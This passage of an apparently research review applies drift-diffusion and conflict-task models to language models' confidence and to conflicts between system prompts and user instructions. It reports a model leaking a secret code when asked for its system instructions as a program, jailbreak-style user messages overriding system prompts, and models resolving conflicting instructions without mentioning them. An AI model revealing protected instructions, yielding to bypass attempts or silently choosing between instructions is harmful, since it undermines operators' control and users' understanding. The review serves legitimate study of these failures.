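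The models learned to estimate their own consistency early in training, and this ability carried over to every subject. They learned to estimate their accuracy later, and only for subjects similar to those in training. Yax and colleagues compare this second ability to that of an outside observer who has watched the model answer similar questions. The first resembles introspection, and it can't distinguish a consistently wrong answer from a consistently right one. This training therefore helps a model signal when it is undecided, but does little about the confident errors that majority voting also fails to correct. The result comes from small models answering without reasoning, and larger ones may detect more of their errors. Human confidence in perceptual judgements also follows self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

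### What accumulation adds to signal detection

None of the studies of language models above needed a measure of time. Signal detection theory describes a diffusion that the experimenter stops at a fixed time. The signal grows with t and the noise only with √t, so after time t the two kinds of stimulus are d′ = 2v√t standard deviations apart. A standard language model answering directly always stops after its last layer, so modeling the accumulation of evidence adds nothing when describing its confidence. Stopping at a fixed time also allows margins of any size, whereas a fixed boundary would make them all the same.

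The two theories make different predictions when the model controls when to stop, as in a reasoning trace or when it can request more evidence. Accumulation predicts that longer traces go with lower confidence when caution is fixed, and that greater caution increases both trace length and confidence. Hosseini and colleagues found that wrong traces are about twice as long as correct ones on average. This shows that length is informative, but not that models use it to estimate their confidence.

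Confidence in errors provides a sharper test. When the experimenter sets the time, confidence should be lowest for errors on easy questions, as in the folded X. When the decider sets the time and uses it to judge difficulty, confidence should be higher for errors on easy questions than on hard ones, because errors on easy questions happen sooner. In the mixture of drift rates 2 and 0.5, errors take an average of 0.48 units of time on easy trials and 0.92 on hard ones, corresponding to confidence of about 0.88 and 0.82. In the dot study on changes of mind, three participants were indeed more confident in their errors when the motion was stronger, and a fourth showed no clear difference. Evidence that arrives after the choice has the opposite effect, so confidence in errors also indicates how much of that evidence people use.

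Response times also help explain a bias towards one answer, which can come from a head start for that answer or from biased weighing of the evidence. Signal detection theory describes both as a shift of the criterion, but response times let researchers separate them. When a language model sticks to an answer it can see, the same analysis could show whether seeing the answer gives that answer a head start or changes how the model weighs the advice, provided the model can choose how much advice to request.

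Accumulation models also predict that unreliable evidence can make people decide faster and more confidently. With a drift rate and a boundary of 1, doubling the variance of the noise lowers accuracy from 88 to 73 per cent and the mean decision time from 0.76 to 0.46. A person who doesn't notice the extra noise will infer from the speed that the decision was easy. Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016), in *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, added such noise to moving dots, and people and monkeys decided faster and with greater confidence. Signal detection theory can explain the greater confidence, because more noise produces more extreme values, but not the faster decisions. An experimenter could repeat this with a language model by sending evidence in separate messages, varying their strength more while keeping the average constant, and recording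 how many messages the model requests and how confident it is when it stops.

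## Hesitation and choice under conflicting instructions

A person who hesitates responds late, may say "um", and sometimes switches to a different choice partway through. Four signs could count as hesitation in a language model: a small logit margin between the two leading answers, an unusually long reasoning trace, hedging words such as "wait", and an answer that the model later reverses.

In a drift-diffusion model, weak evidence produces several such signs together, because the decision takes longer and the running total changes sides more often. A language model can show one sign without the others. A long addition takes many tokens even if no step is in doubt. Hedging words can be a habit of style, since the models in the commitment experiments started sentences with "wait" about as often after their confidence had settled as before. A reversal can come from random sampling alone, while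 the model's probabilities stay the same.

A model's stated confidence is not a reliable measure of its uncertainty. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks. In a quiz with two options per question, stated confidence barely correlated with token probability within a model (median 0.16). In another task, the models classified strings of letters and bet one or two sweets on each answer, and 37 of them always placed the same bet. Gemma 3 27B classified 86.7 per cent of the strings correctly but bet low every time. When the experimenters labelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter on at least 90 per cent of bets, so a low bet often reflected a preference for a label.

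### Conflict and ignorance

A small margin also hides the reason for the split. Suppose two answers both have a logit of 8, so the model chooses each half the time. It would do the same if both had a logit of 1. Now add a third option, asking the user for clarification, with a logit of 5. Its probability is

e⁵ / (e⁸ + e⁸ + e⁵) = 0.02

in the first case and

e⁵ / (e¹ + e¹ + e⁵) = 0.96

in the second. The first case is conflict, in which both answers have strong support, and the second is ignorance, in which neither does. "Strong" is relative here. Adding 7 to every logit changes no probability, so a logit of 8 means something only in comparison with another option, such as asking.

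A model with one running total cannot represent this distinction, because the difference between the two answers is zero in both cases. The information disappears when theorists reduce two accumulators to one. In the leaky competing accumulator, the sum of the two totals changes by

d(y₁ + y₂) = [I₁ + I₂ − (k + w)(y₁ + y₂)] dt + noise

and settles around (I₁ + I₂)/(k + w). With leakage k and suppression w both at 1, the sum settles around 8 if both inputs are 8, and around 1 if both are 1. Shvartsman and colleagues point out that with strong leakage and suppression the sum settles much faster than the difference, which is why the derivation of the drift-diffusion model keeps only the difference.

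A race model distinguishes conflict from ignorance. Suppose each option's accumulator rises steadily at a speed equal to its logit, and the threshold is 40. In the conflict case, the two answers reach the threshold after 5 units of time, before the option of asking, which takes 8. In the ignorance case, asking still takes 8 units but the answers would take 40, so asking wins. However, a strong rival never slows the decision in this simple race. People do slow down under conflict, and to explain that, the accumulators must suppress each other or the race model must subtract one from the other.

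Conflict and ignorance also call for different remedies. Someone who lacks a fact can look it up, but resolving a contradiction between two instructions takes a rule for ranking them. Without such a rule, the person who wrote them has to say which one matters.

### The Stroop and flanker tasks

Psychologists study conflict with tasks in which people respond to one feature of a stimulus and ignore another. In the Stroop task, the word "red" may appear in blue ink, and the person has to name the ink color. In the flanker task, the person presses a left or right key according to a central letter and ignores the letters on either side. On congruent trials both features correspond to the same response, and on incongruent trials they correspond to different ones. People are slower and make more errors on incongruent trials.

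Accuracy on congruent trials is high at all speeds, but on incongruent trials the quickest responses are the least accurate. A standard drift-diffusion model can represent conflict as a lower drift rate, but *Strategy and Processing Speed Eclipse Individual Differences in Control Ability* explains that a drift rate that stays constant during a trial can't account for these fast errors.

The Diffusion Model for Conflict tasks, now about ten years old, adds a second influence that changes over time. Janczyk, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks*, review its theory and uses. The relevant feature produces a steady push, as before. The irrelevant feature produces an automatic pulse of activation that rises quickly and then fades. With the parameter for the pulse's shape set to 2, the running total is

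x(t) = vt ± A (t/τ) exp(1 − t/τ) + noise

where v is the drift rate from the relevant feature, A is the height of the pulse and τ is the time of its peak. The sign is positive on congruent trials and negative on incongruent ones.

Suppose v = 1, A = 0.5, τ = 0.2 and the noise has its usual size. If an experimenter stops the process at a fixed time and takes whichever answer is ahead, accuracy is as follows.

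| Time | Congruent | Incongruent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 16% | 79 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 25% | 69 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 62% | 24 |
| 1 | 85% | 83% | 2 |
| 2 | 92% | 92% | 0 |

Accuracy would start at 50 per cent on both congruent and incongruent trials. On incongruent trials, it then falls below chance before recovering. On congruent trials, it dips in the middle because the benefit of the pulse fades while noise builds up.

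Interference can affect response times and accuracy differently. In the Stroop and flanker tasks, the response-time gap between congruent and incongruent trials usually widens as responses get slower. It narrows in the Simon task, where people respond to a letter's identity and ignore its position on the screen. The pulse can produce either pattern, depending mainly on when it peaks.

Researchers disagree about how evidence and attention change during a trial. In *A revised diffusion model for conflict tasks*, Lee and Sewell (2023) object to the earlier model because, on an incongruent trial, its pulse of irrelevant evidence pushes towards the wrong answer as it rises and towards the right one as it fades. In their revision, the irrelevant evidence can weaken but never reverse. Attention narrows gradually to the central item in the shrinking spotlight model, but improves in one step in the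 dual-stage model. In *Does Attentional Selectivity in the Flanker Task Improve Discretely or Gradually?*, Hübner and Töbel (2012) found that which model fits better depends on the interval between one response and the next stimulus. Gradual and sudden change are thus as hard to tell apart here as within a reasoning trace.

Shvartsman and colleagues derive interference from flankers from ideal reasoning. If a person expects the flankers to match the target, the flankers are evidence about the target. For someone who expects a match on 90 per cent of trials, even perfect knowledge of the flankers adds only log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, to the log odds of the matching answer. Evidence from the target has no such limit, so it eventually outweighs the flankers. If the person expects the flankers to be unrelated to the target, they have no effect, and the model becomes an ordinary drift-diffusion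 model.

### Interference in language models

If language models resolve conflict in a similar way, interference should shrink with more computation, perhaps after growing at first. Available studies mostly use model size as a proxy for the amount of computation.

Hou and colleagues found far more Stroop interference in models than in people. Their text version of the task replaced the ink colour with a written label. The models' average accuracy fell from 92.6 per cent on congruent trials to 55.5 per cent on incongruent ones, while people's fell from 97.6 to 92.5 per cent. On incongruent trials, the models answered with the distracting word 37.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.2 per cent for people.

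In the nine largest models, which had at least 27 billion parameters, interference exceeded the human level by about 4 percentage points, compared with 32 points across all 54 models. But the nine varied widely, and size had no reliable effect in a regression across all the models.

In the flanker task, conflict raised the models' error rate by 12.5 points and people's by 5.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The models' average is misleading because only 18 models performed above chance on the congruent trials. A model that always answers "left" makes as many errors on congruent trials as on incongruent ones, so it shows no interference. Among those 18 models, interference exceeded the human level by 32 points. Any study of how model size affects interference has to account for this, since a small model may show little interference because it can't do the task.

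Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, tested 47 models that accept images. The tasks included Stroop and flanker images and photographs with misleading labels, such as a tennis racket labelled "skateboard". Average accuracy was 85.2 per cent on congruent items and 56.7 per cent on incongruent ones. On harder versions, which added a second conflict, the averages were 63.4 and 29.7 per cent.

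On the easier Stroop and flanker items, interference was large in small models and had almost disappeared in the largest. On the harder items, small models guessed on congruent and incongruent items alike, while larger models scored above chance on the congruent ones and below chance on the incongruent ones. Wang and colleagues compare this with people who have to answer early. People guess in the first 200 milliseconds, show strong interference by 400, and then overcome it. The incongruent column in the table above has the same dip.

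The resemblance is suggestive, but Wang and colleagues used model size in place of time. Models of different sizes also differ in their training and in how well they read text in images, so a curve across models is not the time course of one decision. The dip could appear because a model must read the misleading label well enough to be misled by it. Unlike people given enough time, even the largest models did not recover on the harder tasks.

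Interference can also occur without causing errors. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave familiar words temporary meanings. One conflict prompt states that a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor" under that definition. The right answer is "forest", while "hospital" fits the usual meaning of "doctor". A control prompt instead defines a neutral word, such as "class", as "forest". Wang measured interference as the drop in the log odds of "forest" over "hospital" from the control prompt to the conflict prompt.

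For Gemma 2 2B, these log odds were 16.8 in the control and 8.0 under conflict. The conflict removed more than half of the margin, but log odds of 8 still mean odds of about 3,000 to 1 for the right answer. The model's behaviour therefore changes little, and someone who sees only its answers would see no sign of the hesitation that the large drop in the margin suggests.

All 11 models that Wang tested showed interference on average, ranging from 1.31 log-odds units for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to 2.71 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. With other differences held constant, interference was 0.32 lower for each unit increase in the logarithm of model size and 0.74 lower in models trained to follow instructions. Size does not fully explain the differences, since one of the larger models had the most interference. Except when a word was redefined as its opposite, interference was greater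 if the model normally had a stronger preference for the tempting answer. A diffusion model for conflict would predict this pattern if that preference set the height of the automatic pulse.

Wang also showed why it helps to track the two answers separately. In five small models, copying activations from the control prompt into the conflict prompt at three words restored nearly all of the lost margin. In Gemma 2 2B, this lowered the tempting answer's logit by 3.7 and left the right answer's almost unchanged. When one of the three activations came from a different item, the tempting answer's logit fell further, by 6.0, but the right answer's fell by 8.0, so the margin shrank.

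None of these studies varied how long a single model computed. The closest evidence is that OLMo-2 13B's middle layers favoured Chicago as the capital of Illinois before the model reached its final answer, Springfield. To test the prediction in a reasoning model, an experimenter could force an answer after different amounts of reasoning on the same incongruent question. The conflict model predicts that accuracy will drop below chance early and then recover, while an ordinary diffusion model with a positive drift rate predicts a steady rise.

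### When the user contradicts the system prompt

Developers put standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model reads before the user's message. They also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives the system prompt priority if the two conflict. Conflicts therefore have a correct answer under this hierarchy, just as the instruction to name the ink color determines the correct answer in the Stroop task.

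Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, such as answering in the data format JSON or in plain prose. Each requirement appeared in the system prompt in some trials and in the user's message in others. When only one requirement was present, every model met it at least 94 per cent of the time. When the system prompt and the user's message conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged from 10 per cent, for Llama 3.1 8B, to 96 per cent.

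A model might follow the requirement in the system prompt because that requirement is easier or comes first. The experimenters therefore also put both requirements in the user's message and measured how compliance with a requirement changed when it was in the system prompt instead. Compliance rose by 45 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B and fell by 29 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Two models showed almost no effect. Within the Gemma 4 family, the effect grew with model size.

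A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations could predict which side the model would follow before it wrote its first token. The probe was right 97 per cent of the time, counting both outcomes equally. A classifier given only the pair of requirements, their wording and which one was in the system prompt reached 80 per cent, so the activations added 17 points. Balp-Straffon and colleagues conclude that a model that usually follows the user still has a readable internal signal about the conflict. The signal indicates what the model is about to do, but it doesn't show that the model represents the system prompt as having priority, because any model that sometimes follows one side and sometimes the other must differ internally between the two cases.

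The experimenters could also change the outcome. They trained separate probes on four of the conflicts and averaged the resulting directions in layer 12. Adding this average to the activations raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2 per cent to 39.5 per cent at a strength of 5 and 53.0 per cent at 7, counting only coherent answers. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to just 15.6 per cent, so a direction can predict the outcome well but have little effect on it. The effect of the averaged direction varied widely across the eight combinations of conflict and assignment. At a strength of 7, compliance exceeded 65 per cent in six of them but stayed very low in the other two.

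In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) found that the outcome in the same Llama model becomes readable by about layer 10 of 32. Zeng also measured how much each instruction contributed, through the attention layers, to the first word of the answer. In 25.6 per cent of conflicts between system and user, the two instructions pushed that word in opposite directions. The system instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5 per cent of cases. When the conflicting instructions were instead attributed to a majority and a minority of professionals, the majority's contributed at least as much in 71 per cent of cases. Social pressure thus influenced this model far more than the formal ranking of system over user instructions did.

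### Conflicts that models do not mention

Sometimes instructions conflict and neither has priority. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five models two opposing personas with equal authority in one system prompt. For example, a model might be told to be both risk-seeking and risk-averse, then asked whether to bet a day's income on a horse race. When asked directly whether the personas were compatible, the models said they were not in 33 per cent of responses and mentioned a tension in another 63 per cent. When carrying out a task, they stated the incompatibility in 7 per cent of responses, mentioned a tension in another 43 per cent, and did not mention the conflict in the remaining half.

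The models followed only one persona in 45 per cent of task responses, combined the two in 30 per cent, answered separately for each in 23 per cent, and refused in 2 per cent. The combined answers often favoured one side. In compromises between a buyer's and a seller's perspective, 62 per cent favoured the buyer. The way the prompt presented the personas changed the form of the answer far more than ordinary paraphrasing did. Naming the personas separately led to more separate answers, and merging their traits into one description led to more one-sided answers.

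*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models detect contradictions in a request and whether they mention them when fulfilling it. A typical request asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87.3 per cent on detection, using a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. When it had to fulfil such requests, it mentioned the conflict in only 45 per cent of cases, asking for clarification in 36 per cent and explaining how it had resolved the conflict in 9 per cent. GPT-4o detected conflicts almost as well but answered without comment in 97.5 per cent of cases with one or two conflicts. Part of the gap between detecting and mentioning conflicts may arise because a direct question about compatibility prompts a model to look for one, which *ConInstruct* guarded against by including requests without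 contradictions.

The example with logits of 8, 8 and 5 has the same outcome. Both instructions give equally strong support to an answer, yet the model rarely asks for clarification. But the example holds the support for asking constant, whereas He et al. found that GPT-4o and the Claude models became more likely to mention conflicts as the number of conflicts increased, so conflict itself seems to add some support for asking. In a race model, the input for abstaining from a factual question would grow when support for both answers is weak, but the input for asking would also need to grow when support for both is strong.

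### The right choice, carried out wrongly

A model can also choose the right instruction and then fail to carry it out. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) uses conflicts in which each instruction tells the model to do something to the text of the other. The system prompt might tell the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user asks it to swap capital and small letters in the system prompt. A program generates the exact right answer to each. Six models gave the answer the system prompt required in 9.7 to 55.0 per cent of cases.

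Most of the failures behind these figures were mistakes in processing the text rather than disobedience. The researchers compared each model's stated choice of task with its answer. In eight of nine models, the stated choice was right but the text processing was wrong in 69 to 98 per cent of the failures examined. The exception was Gemma 4 12B, which more often misidentified the instructions or the text they applied to.

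The percentages exclude answers that perfectly carried out the user's instruction, which are the clearest cases of choosing the wrong instruction. The exclusion matters little for most models. Qwen3.5-9B failed on about 7,650 conflicts, and the analysis covers 7,511 of them. For Gemma 4 12B, it covers only 3,272 of about 5,500 failures, so some 2,200 answers probably did what the user asked.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) describes a case in which the system prompt contained a secret code and forbade the model to reveal it. When the user asked for the system instructions as a computer program, the model's reasoning trace mentioned the ban, but its answer included the code.

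Sequential sampling models describe how a person chooses a response and assume that the person then carries it out. Mistakes in carrying it out would distort the models' estimates. Suppose a language model chooses the system prompt's instruction 95 per cent of the time and carries it out correctly in 60 per cent of those cases. Observed compliance is then 57 per cent. Treating compliance as a two-way choice gives log odds of 0.28 in favour of the system prompt, when the actual choices give 2.94.

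### Starting point, drift or fixed rule

The system prompt's priority over the user could affect the decision in several ways. Under a fixed rule, the model would follow the system prompt in every conflict it recognises, however strongly the user words a request. A biased starting point would place the model closer to the system prompt's option at the outset, but the user's instruction could still overcome this bias. An effect on the drift rate would give the system prompt more weight throughout the decision.

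Most models do not behave as if they had a fixed rule for resolving conflicting instructions. In experiments by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, more authoritative wording in the system prompt raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 percentage points. User messages that imitated attempts to bypass safety training lowered compliance to 2 per cent or less in two Llama models. Gemma 4 31B comes closest to a fixed rule, mostly following the system prompt under every combination of styles.

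The distance between conflicting instructions also affects which one a model follows. Kariyappa and Suh used a system prompt to tell Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English, inserted unrelated exchanges, and then had the user ask for an answer in French. Compliance with the system prompt fell from 61.7 per cent after one inserted exchange to zero after eight, although the model still detected the conflict almost every time when asked directly. If the model followed the system prompt whenever it recognised a conflict, compliance should not have fallen in this way, but it may not check for conflicts unless prompted. The decline resembles the recency effect in direct answers in the letter-counting experiments.

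The choice between a starting point and a drift rate is harder, because both can produce the same overall compliance. For two otherwise equally strong instructions, with boundaries at 1 and −1, a drift rate of 0.5 towards the system prompt gives 73 per cent compliance and a mean decision time of 0.92. A starting point of 0.46 with no drift also gives 73 per cent compliance, with a mean time of 0.79. The two also differ in how compliance changes with decision time.

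| How priority works | Compliance in the fastest decisions | Compliance in the slowest decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Starting point of 0.46 | Nearly 100% | About 50% |
| Drift rate of 0.5 | 73% | 73% |
| Early pull towards the user, later control | Low | High |

The last row applies the conflict model to instructions, with the user's request as the automatic influence and the hierarchy as the control that arrives later. A starting point that varies from trial to trial could also make fast decisions less compliant. In people, this variation seems too weak to explain the whole effect. In *Conflict resolution in the Eriksen flanker task*, it reduced the accuracy of a fitted model's fast responses, but not enough to match the very low accuracy observed in the fastest responses.

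No published study appears to have fitted a diffusion model for conflict tasks to a language model's answers. The existing data on conflicting instructions can provide evidence against a fixed rule but can't distinguish between the other accounts, because they record which instruction the model followed, not how long it took to decide. In Llama 3.1 8B, the outcome could already be read before the model produced its first token, so the length of its answer couldn't be used to measure decision time.

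A suitable experiment would use a reasoning model and instructions that are trivial to carry out, such as answering with one of two words. It would sample each prompt many times, because mixing easy and hard conflicts could also make compliance fall in slower decisions. Varying the wording of each instruction separately would show whether the system prompt adds a constant advantage or changes how much the other evidence counts. Forcing answers at several points in the reasoning trace would reveal any early bias towards the user's instruction. The experiment should also let the model ask which instruction to follow, since conflict and ignorance would again look the same if it could only answer with one of the two words.
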